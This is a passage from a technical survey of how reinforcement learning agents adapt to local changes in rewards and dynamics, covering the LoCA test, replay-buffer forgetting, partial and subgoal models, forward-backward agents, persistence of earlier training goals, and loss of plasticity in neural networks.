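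In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom with the car almost at rest. Van Seijen and colleagues report the LoCA regret for six settings of MuZero. All six had a lower regret than Sarsa(λ), but none reached 0. The researchers found this surprising because the task is so simple and MuZero had done well on Atari games. With settings that added more noise to its search, MuZero didn't settle on the correct policy. The researchers also tried PlaNet, which searches for a good sequence of actions inside its world model. PlaNet never learned the original task, probably because the task takes 80 to 120 steps, so it received no score.

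### From a score to a verdict

Two years later, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test. In the original version, regret depended heavily on where the evaluation runs started and on the time limit. In an environment with random events, even a perfect agent sometimes ends up at the wrong exit, so its regret can't be 0. Any regret above 0 measures how fast the agent relearns from fresh experience of the whole environment, which model-free agents can do too. The gap between MuZero's regret of 2.2 and Sarsa's 7.3 is therefore weak evidence about how well MuZero plans.

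The 2022 version gives a yes-or-no result instead. It compares the agent's average return with the best possible return, including while the agent is still confined to the zone. An agent is *adaptive* if it comes close to the best return both before and after the change, and non-adaptive if it does so only before. If the agent never learns the original task, the test is inconclusive. Training everywhere again at the end now only checks whether the agent can learn the new task at all.

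Wan and colleagues ran this version on PlaNet and DreamerV2, which trains an actor and a critic on sequences imagined by its world model. The agents controlled a two-part arm from camera images, with targets in opposite corners. Neither agent adapted. When the agents kept their old data, neither exceeded 80% of the best return under any setting tried, even after training resumed everywhere. DreamerV2 stayed with the worse target even after much longer training.

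### Four causes of failure

To find out why, Wan and colleagues began with three simple agents that stored their models in tables. All three learned the original task equally well, but only one adapted to the change in reward. It used a one-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states, so the change at T1 was eventually reflected in the value of every state.

The second agent had the same model but updated only the value of the state it was in, so the values outside the zone never changed while it was confined there. MuZero has a similar problem because it trains its value function partly on value estimates that its search produced earlier and stored with each visited state. For states outside the zone, those stored estimates still reflect the reward of 4, and replaying them trains the value function toward the old values again. Wan and colleagues believe this explains part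 of MuZero's poor result.

The third agent's model predicted where the agent would be in two steps if it took a given action and then followed its usual policy. That policy headed for T1, so the model predicted that the agent would step back after a step towards T2. A successor representation learned under the old policy would have the same weakness here, although it passed reward revaluation at the fork, where the agent couldn't turn round after choosing a path.

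After the change, Sarsa(λ) kept walking to T1 and collecting a reward of 1. The two agents that failed earned even less, because they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. A low return in this test can therefore result from partly updated values as well as from continuing the old behavior.

The remaining two causes concern what a neural network learns from its *replay buffer*, the store of past steps on which an agent trains. Together they create a dilemma. If the buffer keeps old steps, they interfere with the new ones, as they did in replay at the fork. When a share x of the remembered visits to T1 are old, the average reward that the network learns to predict is

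4x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 3x

This is more than the 2 available at T2 whenever x is above one third, so the agent can still prefer T1 after seeing the new reward more often than the old one.

Deleting the old steps removes this error but causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network trained only on new examples loses what it learned from earlier ones. When Wan and colleagues emptied DreamerV2's buffer at the moment of the change and refilled it with steps from random movement, its world model learned the correct reward for T1. But the model had no data from outside the zone, and its reward predictions there became completely wrong, so it no longer predicted that T2 was better than T1.

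An agent can avoid the dilemma if it learns about each place almost separately. Wan and colleagues modified an older version of Dyna that uses a linear model in which each input affects the predictions for only a few others. Their version planned from states it had visited, and it adapted in Mountain Car even when half the car's moves were random. The neural-network version did not adapt with any buffer size they tried.

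### Deleting only what the new data replace

The usual buffer deletes its oldest step when it is full, wherever that step happened. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed this rule:

1. At the start of training, the agent moves at random and learns an embedding for each state, so that states one action apart have similar embeddings. It then keeps this measure of distance fixed.
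2. Whenever it takes a new step, it finds all the stored steps that began within a certain distance of the new one.
3. If there are already as many of these as the limit allows, it deletes the oldest of them.
4. It stores the new step.

Suppose the limit is 100 steps per neighbourhood. Then 100 new steps near T1 replace all the old ones there and leave the steps near T2 untouched, without the agent having to be told that anything has changed.

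With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted in Mountain Car and in a small grid world shown to the agent as an image. In Mountain Car, the buffer held about 30,000 steps at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

In the grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers also came close to the best return for a while after the change. During that time, new steps far outnumbered old ones near T1, but the buffers still held some steps from elsewhere. Performance fell again as the buffers deleted those steps. An agent tested before this drop could appear to have solved the problem.

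PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences and blanked out the outdated rewards in them. Both agents then adapted in the task with the arm, and DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets moved between episodes. DreamerV2's predictions match the two sides of the dilemma:

| DreamerV2's buffer | Predicted reward at T1 (now 1) | Reward at T2 |
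|---|---|---|
| Large, deletes the oldest steps | About 2.5 | Not enough to outweigh T1 |
| Small, deletes the oldest steps | About 1 | Forgotten |
| Local forgetting | About 1 | Remembered |

A network would predict 2.5 if half of its stored visits to T1 came from before the reward changed. The success of local forgetting shows that these agents failed largely because of their data, since their planning worked once the model was correct.

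Only rewards changed in these experiments, and random movement was enough to explore the environment. A new wall could move states that were one action apart much farther apart, so the agent would have to relearn its measure of distance. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also note that the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and that longer tasks might require changes to DreamerV2's planning as well.

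### A separate model for each region

Even with a better buffer, a single network still has to relearn everything together. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model instead. The agent explores at random and groups states by their rewards. In every run it found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. Each group has its own data and model. When a classifier detects a reward that doesn't fit what the agent has seen, the agent deletes the data for the group where the reward occurred and retrains only that group's model. It keeps updating its value function with all the models, drawing equally on each group so that the many new steps from T1 don't crowd out the others.

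Keeping three complete models took three times the memory and computing time of an ordinary agent. A smaller version, which shares one network across the groups and gives each only a separate output for predicting reward, used about as much as an ordinary agent. Both versions adapted much faster than local forgetting in the two tasks used to compare them, and the smaller version also did so in PlaNet and Dreamer.

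Alver and colleagues also made two harder versions of the test. In LoCA1, rewards vary randomly around their averages, which remain 4, 2 and 0 before the change and 1, 2 and 0 afterwards. LoCA2 adds a change in the dynamics by making the zone around T1 slippery, so that moves there go wrong with a probability of 0.2. They report similar results in both versions, with the ordinary agents failing and partial models adapting fastest.

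LoCA2 is a mild test of transition revaluation. The agent can't leave the zone, so slipping inside it hardly affects whether T1 or T2 is the better destination from outside. The less demanding version of the agent, as Alver and colleagues describe it, freezes everything except one reward output after the change. It therefore can't learn that the floor is slippery, and its success suggests it didn't need to. A test closer to swapping the paths at the fork would make an area near one exit lead to the other exit.

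Grouping states by reward also suits this test unusually well because the rewards have three distinct levels and the change affects only one. If rewards varied gradually from place to place, the agent would need another way to decide which states each model covers.

### Spreading the news through subgoals

Even with a correct model, the agent has to carry the changed value back to distant states. If it updates one step at a time, news from 40 steps away needs at least 40 updates in the right order. Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, shorten the journey by planning over a small set of subgoals, such as the doorways between rooms. For each pair of neighbouring subgoals g and g′, the agent learns the discounted reward r(g, g′) that it collects on the way and a discount Γ(g, g′) that is smaller for longer or less reliable trips. It then updates

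v(g) = max over nearby g′ of [ r(g, g′) + Γ(g, g′) v(g′) ]

With subgoals ten steps apart and γ = 0.99, a reliable trip from one subgoal to the next has a discount factor of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and a change in reward spreads across 40 steps in four updates. The agent never has to predict the states between subgoals, so prediction errors don't build up along the way.

The agent estimates the value of an ordinary state from nearby subgoals in the same way. It uses this estimate as the potential in potential-based shaping, which rewards progress towards promising subgoals. After reaching the goal once in a grid of four rooms, a simple model-free learner had updated only the value of its last step. With subgoals and models learned beforehand, it received feedback on every action in the same episode.

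Because the subgoal values are used only for reward shaping, errors in them shouldn't change which policy is best, but they can slow learning or lead the agent to settle on a worse policy. The latter happened with neural networks, where the shaping bonuses were sometimes ten times as large as the real reward. Scaling the bonuses down or capping them fixed this, but capping removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

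Lo and colleagues tested a change in reward in the four rooms. The agent knew the shorter of two routes to the goal when a lava pool appeared on it. Each step in the lava gave a reward of −20 instead of the usual −1. Over 200 runs for each arrangement of subgoals, agents switched to the longer route fastest when there were subgoals on both routes or only on the longer one. They switched more slowly when the subgoals were only on the shorter route or when neither route had a complete chain of them.

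The agent sometimes switched routes quickly without re-evaluating its options. With subgoals on both routes, the estimated values quickly fell along the old route but not the new one, as they should. With subgoals only on the new route, the estimates hardly changed at first, and the agent switched because the subgoals drew it that way. In a separate experiment without lava, the same arrangement made it settle for the longer route.

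The researchers chose the subgoals by hand in all these experiments. The agent could also walk the whole route again after the lava appeared, whereas LoCA confines it to the changed area. So although goal-space planning is a plausible way to spread a changed value quickly, these results don't show that it would pass LoCA.

### Newer world-model agents

The failures of MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2020 to 2022 and the remedies from 2023 and 2024, so they don't establish how the world-model agents of 2026 would do. Recent work has mostly studied how agents recover when they can gather new experience throughout a changed environment. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a scale-model car using DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, needed about 10,000 further steps to adapt to a single change in its dynamics.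 The paper leaves changes in reward to future work. This experiment is closer to the retraining at the end of the 2020 test than to re-evaluation using new experience from only a small area.

In LoCA, the agent also doesn't have to discover the change, because every episode starts next to it. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), DreamerV2 kept taking a longer route around lava because its world model still predicted harm. The longer route still reached the goal, so nothing the agent experienced corrected the prediction.

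Researchers are still working on the replay dilemma. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors its prediction errors and, when they reveal a change, shrinks its buffer to discard old data. This should help when the whole environment has changed, but in LoCA it could delete what the agent knows about T2, unless the agent also considers location when choosing which data to discard. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when deleting data by age is useful, and distinguishes permanent changes from recurring ones. If the old conditions return, an agent that has deleted its data about them may have to learn them again.

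## Changed dynamics, further training and goals that persist

An agent wouldn't have to relearn old conditions if it had trained under many different ones and could recognize which applied. Forward-backward agents learn, without any reward, to predict which states they will visit, and can then use whatever reward function a trainer gives them. They seem well suited to training under many conditions for this reason, but the states they will visit depend on the dynamics, and the standard method has no input that identifies the dynamics.

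### A wall with one door

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the training data come from several environments, the forward-backward method averages future visits over all their dynamics, so policies for different environments interfere with one another.

Suppose a wall has a single door, on the left in half the training worlds and on the right in the rest, and the agent sees only its own position. In the combined data, stepping forward at the left-hand spot leads through the wall half the time. Temporal-difference learning treats this as a door that opens at random on each try. If the agent keeps stepping forward there, the discounted first visit m that it expects to the far side, at γ = 0.9, satisfies

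m = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 m

This gives m = 0.91, although the true value is 1 in half the worlds and 0 in the others. If the right-hand spot is four steps away, walking there first is worth only 0.9⁴ × 0.91 = 0.60, so an agent that starts on the left pushes there instead. If the door is on the right, the agent pushes against solid wall forever, because it chooses by position and its position never changes.

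Bobrin and colleagues observed this interference in a small grid with movable doors. When they trained an agent on one layout, most randomly drawn task vectors led to the same action at a given position, but after training on a mixture of layouts, different vectors led to different actions. In a larger grid of four rooms, the standard agent tried to move straight through walls.

They also prove an upper limit on how much return such an agent can lose. The limit depends on the network's worst error across all the training environments, and that error can't shrink when the same network has to cover more of them. More environments may still help in practice if they bring more data.

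### Recognizing the dynamics

The first remedy, Belief-FB, adds a network that takes a short record of the agent moving around at random, without rewards, and summarizes it as a *context vector*. This network learns to produce the vector by predicting the next state from the current state and action. The forward network then takes the vector as an extra input. In the door example, a record with one failed step on the left shows that the door is on the right, so the forward network can predict 0 visits through the left-hand spot instead of 0.91.

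Rotation-FB also changes the practice tasks. Standard training draws task vectors from all directions, so different environments compete for the same directions. Rotation-FB draws them from a cone around the context vector, which gives each set of dynamics its own region. The upper bound on lost return then depends on the most crowded cone instead of the number of environments. The proof of this bound assumes that each cone has its own parameters, which isn't true of ordinary networks.

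Bobrin and colleagues tested the agents in four-room grids, scored by the share of goals reached, and on a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk forwards in wind. The training winds covered three quarters of all directions, and the unseen winds came from the remaining quarter.

| Agent | Rooms, seen | Rooms, unseen | Wind, seen | Wind, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward | 0.25 | 0.15 | 390 | 250 |
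| Belief-FB | 0.70 | 0.40 | 680 | 550 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.85 | 0.61 | 740 | 640 |
| Standard, told which environment it is in | 0.90 | 0.10 | 780 | 50 |

The last agent received a label for each environment. It did best in familiar environments and worst in new ones, because a new environment's label carries no information about how it works. The context vectors encode how an environment works. For the walking robot, they formed a circle that matched the wind direction, and the vectors for unseen winds fell in the right places on it.

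The record had to be about as long as a full episode of 100 steps, and longer records added little. Training on more layouts helped, up to about 25 layouts. Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few kinds of change and that random movement may not reveal the dynamics of a more complex environment. The dynamics also stayed fixed within each episode, so the tests don't show how the agents would cope if a door closed while they were heading for it.

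A later method changes how the agent chooses its policy once it has a task. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* that the usual task vector is an average over stored states, so states that are common in the data dominate it. Their method starts from this vector and adjusts it step by step to increase an estimate of the return. The estimate weights each state's reward by the ratio of how often a candidate policy would visit the state to how often the state appears in the data. The forward and backward networks supply this ratio. If a rewarded state makes up 1% of the data but the policy would spend 10% of its time there, its reward counts ten times as much.

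The networks stay fixed during this search, and the agent needs no new experience. The average return over 16 control tasks rose from 592.5 to 627.2. On a harder benchmark, the average success rate rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, with better results in five of eight environments. All these tests used new tasks with familiar dynamics. The visit ratios come from the dynamics of the training data, so the method alone wouldn't detect that a door had closed.

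### Training on one goal and then another

If an agent can't adapt with what it has already learned, its trainers can train it further. Brown and Young studied what happens to an agent's old preferences when they do. Their mazes were grids of 8 by 8 squares, each containing one goal object. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.1. The objects came in 12 combinations of three colours and four shapes. They trained one agent on each combination, then trained copies of all 12 agents on each of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 agents in the main analysis. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

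They then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes per pair. Adding one new colour and two new shapes gave 24 objects and 276 pairs. They also trained 190 agents in mazes that contained a second, unrewarded object. Across these agents and the original 108, the preference scores correctly predicted 89.73% of held-out comparisons, excluding near-ties.

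An agent trained first with a blue diamond as its goal and then with a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage. To check that the first stage caused this preference, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. Features from the first goal kept much of their value, whether or not the two goals shared another feature. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more kinds of object.

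The order of training mattered when the goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, because its old preference for red had blocked a new preference for crosses. Crosses gained more value when the red cross came first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

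### Predicting preferences from training history

To explain these effects, Brown and Young built a model that represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers, compared with the 4.8 million parameters in the agent's network. In the simplest form of the model, each number is the value of one colour or shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its two features. When an object is the only one in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v), where σ is the same logistic function used in learning from people's choices.

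The model simulates training by adjusting these numbers to increase

p + τ h(p)

Here p is the chance of reaching the goal, and h(p) is its entropy, which is largest when p is one half. The entropy term keeps p below 1, because the real agents weren't perfect either. Setting the slope of this expression to 0 gives v = 1/τ. The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so training stops when the goal's value is about 1.4, which corresponds to about an 80% chance of reaching it.

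Suppose all features start at 0 and learn equally fast. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 0.7 each. A red cross then already has a value of 0.7 because it is red. Training on it only has to add another 0.7, which red and cross share equally:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
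| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

This small calculation reproduces the persistence of old values, the blocking of new ones and the effect of training order. Diamond keeps its value through the second stage because nothing in that stage changes it. Red gains value, which leaves less for cross, and reversing the order swaps the values of diamond and cross. Blocking works like Byrnes's "finders keepers" effect, in which little prediction error remains to give a new cue value when another cue already predicts the reward.

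The full model adds a table of weights that allows the values of some features to be learned faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. In the fitted version, about two thirds of any increase in the value of a red cross goes to its shape. The model has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents.

Brown and Young tested its predictions on training histories that they had left out of the fitting. In a harder test, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the preferences of agents with two. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, so lower numbers are better:

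| Model | Histories left out | One stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Considers only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Guesses at random | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The model predicts clearly better than one that uses only the last stage, so earlier goals have predictable effects. The evidence that it captures order is weaker. A model that does not use order does almost as well on held-out histories, partly because order matters only when goals share a feature.

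The model also correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear comparisons, but these came from the data used to fit it. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this figure to 79.03%. The model had a mismatch of 0.151 when fitted to all the data. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's choices, instead of predicting them from its training, reduced the mismatch only to 0.125. Giving every object its own value, instead of the sum of its feature values, reduced it to 0.092. Most of the mismatch would therefore remain in any model that gives each object a single score.

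Each agent had only one random starting point, and all used the same network design and training method in similar mazes. The objects were also combinations of a few colours and shapes, which suits a model that adds up features. It isn't clear what the equivalent features would be for an agent with more complicated goals.

### When a network stops learning

Brown and Young relate blocking to *loss of plasticity*, the declining ability of a network to learn from new data. A network that has lost plasticity fails to improve even when it could earn much more reward. In their model, however, blocking doesn't require this decline. An agent that goes to anything red will usually reach a red cross, so it has little left to learn. The agent's training curves support this explanation, since performance didn't always drop when the goal changed to an object with a feature that the agent already pursued.

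Loss of plasticity is also distinct from catastrophic forgetting. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports both in Rainbow, a value-based agent that plays Atari games. The agent cycled through five games, playing each for 20 million frames at a time. In most games, it learned more slowly on each return and ended with a lower score, until it stopped improving. An agent that forgot everything between visits but could still learn would have repeated its first performance every time, so forgetting alone can't explain Rainbow's decline.

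Abbas and colleagues repeated the experiment with different modes of the same game, which change its dynamics. In Breakout, performance clearly declined over repeated visits, especially in modes that let the player steer or catch the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on each return, and in Space Invaders it continued to play well in all but one mode. A change in dynamics therefore doesn't always cause a loss of plasticity, and they found it hard to predict which changes would.

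The network's weights changed less on each successive visit to the game Alien, although the prediction error stayed large. Each unit outputs 0 when its input is negative, and its incoming weights then receive no correction. Fewer and fewer units were active, so less of the network could learn. Replacing each unit with a pair, one active when the input is positive and the other when it is negative, helped the agent continue learning.

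In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. The robot learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic method that Brown and Young also used. It walked well until the first change, then got worse with every new level of friction. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. An agent can lose plasticity even in a constant environment because its changing behaviour keeps changing its training data.

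Two remedies largely preserved the robot's ability to learn. One penalizes large weights. The other, *continual backpropagation*, regularly gives new random weights to a tiny share of the units that the network uses least. Both worked without anyone telling the agent that the friction had changed.

### Recent evidence on the causes

Researchers still disagree about what causes the loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two mechanisms and focuses on the weakening of gradients, which are used to update a network's weights. This fits the shrinking gradients in Rainbow. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism in PPO that works in the opposite direction.

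The agents studied by Grieco and colleagues choose an average action and add random noise with standard deviation σ, which training often reduces to nearly 0. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gradients grow as σ shrinks, and the training objective becomes more sharply curved as a function of the network's weights. If this curvature grows in proportion to 1/σ², halving σ quadruples it and reduces the largest safe learning step to a quarter of its size. Steps that were safe earlier in training can then overshoot. An agent with a very small σ also tries few new actions, so its apparent inability to learn may be partly a failure to explore.

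It helps to test the network separately from the agent's choice of actions. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, do this by asking a network to learn small random changes to its own outputs. They define its plasticity as

plasticity = (error before − error after) ÷ error before

If a fixed number of training steps reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8. Bordne and Biedenkapp used this test on actor-critic agents that controlled three simulated bodies, with different amounts of noise in their observations and actions. Plasticity fell most early in training. Noise sped up the decline on harder tasks but could help preserve plasticity on easier ones.

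Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps improved learning on the two harder tasks, more so as observations became noisier. In the most difficult settings, however, the main problem was the critic's runaway value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. Such estimates can make an agent fail even when it could otherwise still learn.

Larger networks seem to delay plasticity loss, the decline in a network's ability to learn. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of each. After every cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, a language outside the cycle. Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, became worse at learning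 it after the first cycle. A model with 83 million did so only after the seventh. All the models with up to 314 million parameters eventually declined, and the delay grew more slowly than model size. The decline also occurred when the mixture of languages stayed constant. These models weren't reinforcement learning agents, but the results make it unlikely that the decline is specific to small networks that play games.

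### Noticing, propagating and learning a change

An agent that keeps following an old route may be failing in any of three ways. Suppose someone locks a gate on the delivery robot's usual route and opens a better one elsewhere:

- **It doesn't notice the change.** The robot never tries the new route, so it has no information about it. This also happened to the agent at the fork that kept going left, and to DreamerV2 when it kept walking around lava that was no longer there.
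- **It doesn't propagate the change.** The robot has met the locked gate and correctly predicts, when it stands there, that the gate won't open. At the depot it still chooses the old route because the values there haven't changed.
- **It can't learn the change.** The robot has stored hundreds of failed attempts to open the gate and has trained on them, but its network still predicts that the gate will open.

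The robot behaves the same way when it leaves the depot in each case, but the remedies differ. A robot that hasn't noticed the new route needs to explore or receive information about it. If the correct prediction hasn't propagated back to the depot, the robot needs more planning or replay, but no new experience. If its network can't learn, more replay may not help, but a reset or continual backpropagation might.

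A few tests can separate the three. Starting the robot beside the gate ensures that it encounters the lock, as LoCA does with a changed reward. If the robot's predictions at the gate then become correct but its choice at the depot doesn't, the change hasn't propagated. If the predictions at the gate stay wrong, one can train a new network on the same stored data. If the new network succeeds, the old one has probably lost plasticity. If it fails too, the problem may be the data, for example because old steps through the open gate outnumber the new ones. Local forgetting solves this problem, but resetting the networks wouldn't if the robot kept its old data.

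The standard forward-backward agent in the door example fails to notice the change even though it repeatedly runs into the wall, because its policy has no input that could carry this information. Belief-FB adds that input as a context vector. Once the agent has the right vector, its predictions already cover distant states, so no update has to spread from the door to the agent's starting position.

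A goal can also persist without any of these failures. The agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept its preference for blue, but the second stage contained no blue objects, so pursuing them never reduced its reward. Nothing in that stage would have trained even a perfectly plastic network to drop the preference. In Brown and Young's model, adding an unrewarded blue object to the second-stage mazes would lower the value of blue, because going to it interferes with reaching the cross. Trainers who want to remove an old goal may therefore have to include situations in which pursuing it reduces the agent's reward.
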